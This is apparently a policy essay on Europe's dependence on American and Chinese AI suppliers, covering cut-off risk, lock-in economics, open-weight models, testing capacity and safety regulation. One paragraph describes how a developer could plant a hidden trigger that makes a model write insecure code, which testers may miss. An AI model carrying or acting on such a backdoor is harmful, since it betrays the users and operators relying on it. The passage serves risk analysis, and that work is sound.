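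It is hard to decide which AI systems to protect against a sudden cut-off. One sensible test is how much damage a cut-off would do before users could switch. If a translation service can move to another model in an afternoon, it hardly matters who makes the current one. A railway that would need two years to replace its scheduling system needs a supplier nobody can order to stop, or a tested substitute. By this test, governments should worry most about systems that are both essential and slow to replace, even if they use ordinary AI.

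Ballesteros and Berild Lundblad suggest that public contracts could make dependence less risky by requiring suppliers to make their systems easy to move, provide a fallback and pay penalties when a service disappears. Penalties would probably do little against an export order, because a court may excuse a supplier that stopped in order to obey the law. Portability and a working fallback are more useful, since they help no matter who is to blame. The two researchers also warn against buying European for its own sake, because a less secure European product can leave its users weaker. Their warning is a problem for Macron's European preference.

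### Who would profit from Europe's factories

Some advocates of cooperation see a natural bargain in which America builds the models and Europe contributes its factories, machinery and industrial data. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, calls this "a narrative of vassalage". The models would need a company's processes, prices, contracts and trade secrets, usually on an American company's servers. She doubts that this information would stay in Europe.

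Caffarra's best argument is that a supplier gains bargaining power as its customers come to depend on it. Suppose an American model raises a German machine maker's profits by €10 million a year, and a cheap alternative would raise them by €8 million. The American supplier can then charge at most €2 million more than the alternative. After five years the machine maker has rebuilt its factory around the American model, and switching would be so disruptive that the alternative would raise profits by only €1 million a year. The supplier can now charge up to €9 million more than the alternative, and most of the gain from AI goes to America. Caffarra says Europe has already been through this with app stores and search engines, which businesses joined on attractive terms and then could not leave.

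Caffarra goes too far in suggesting that contracts almost never hold in the long run. Companies can also avoid some of the trap by keeping control of their own data and regularly testing a second model. The German company in the example keeps its bargaining power for as long as it can actually switch. Caffarra herself notes that open-weight models, the kind of alternative it would need, have significantly narrowed the gap with American models.

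Caffarra accepts that Europe needs more compute, but asks why American cloud companies should be the ones to build it.

### Chinese models on European servers

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Caffarra reports that they are becoming widely used in Europe. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers gains independence that no contract with an American lab can match, because no government can switch the model off from abroad and the company's data can stay on those servers. If it uses the developer's online service instead, its data goes to the developer.

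Access to future versions is less certain, because Beijing could forbid Chinese labs to publish their weights, or the labs could decide to sell access instead. In *Europe 2031*, the United States and China both ban open-weight frontier models after criminals use one for a wave of ransomware attacks in 2027. European companies could keep the copies they had, but these would fall further behind each month.

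A Chinese developer could also hide a flaw in a model, for instance by training it to write insecure code under certain conditions. Testers may miss it because they would have to guess what triggers it. Chinese models may avoid subjects that Beijing censors, which matters to a school but hardly to a factory. Their safeguards have also been weaker, as the American tests of DeepSeek's R1 showed, so a European operator would have to add its own.

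One Chinese view is that European technological sovereignty may be an illusion. That is hard to dispute if a German company runs a Chinese model on American chips in an American company's data centre. But a company that owns the chips can keep running the model even if both Washington and Beijing object. It still depends on both countries for upgrades, though losing those would affect it more slowly and be easier to manage than losing a service within 90 minutes.

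### What each option would do for safety

A European project to build frontier models would add another competitor, which can make a race more dangerous when rivals fear each other's success. None of the four proposals clearly requires such a project. Caudron rejects the idea outright, and Europe 2031 would mostly use its data centres to run other people's models. Its forecasters think that building in Europe would not increase the world's total compute, because chip factories are working near full capacity. If they are right, their plan would change where AI runs more than how fast it develops.

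A data centre in France is also open to French inspectors. European governments could require its operator to report incidents, or one day to help verify an international limit on training. But they would be in a weak position to insist if they had just promised the operator lighter rules to attract it. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* objects that the scenario presents one kind of AI risk and one set of solutions as if no others mattered. A government that fears losing access above all else may hesitate to enforce safety rules against the companies that provide it.

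Using Chinese open-weight models adds little danger in itself, because anyone can already download them. But if testers later find that an open-weight model helps people make weapons, no regulator can recall it, whereas Washington could withdraw Fable 5.

The June order is an odd precedent for safety. The US government stopped the release of a frontier model within hours, a power many advocates of regulation had wanted governments to have. But it acted without a published standard, over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily let the government vet models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

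Europe already has such a law in the AI Act. Before the restriction, a Commission spokesperson said the EU's AI Office would obtain access to Mythos if necessary once it gained enforcement powers in August 2026, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission later credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic for ENISA's access, so its powers remained largely untested in this case.

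Better testing would help under any of the proposals. ENISA and the Commission's research centre plan to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. Its value will depend on when testers get the models. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. ENISA was still testing Mythos 5 after 5.1 came out, and Britain's institute had not received 5.1 either, according to Techzine. Testers who get a model months after its release can warn users but can't delay the release.

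Europe could also use its industrial position to mediate between the United States and China. Europe 2031 describes mediation as possibly the most important task for a coalition of middle powers. If the two powers ever agreed to limit the training of frontier models, each would want to know how many advanced chips the other could make. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, so it could help track them. ASML would then support an agreement that both powers had accepted, and Europe would not have to threaten an embargo that would hurt its own partners.
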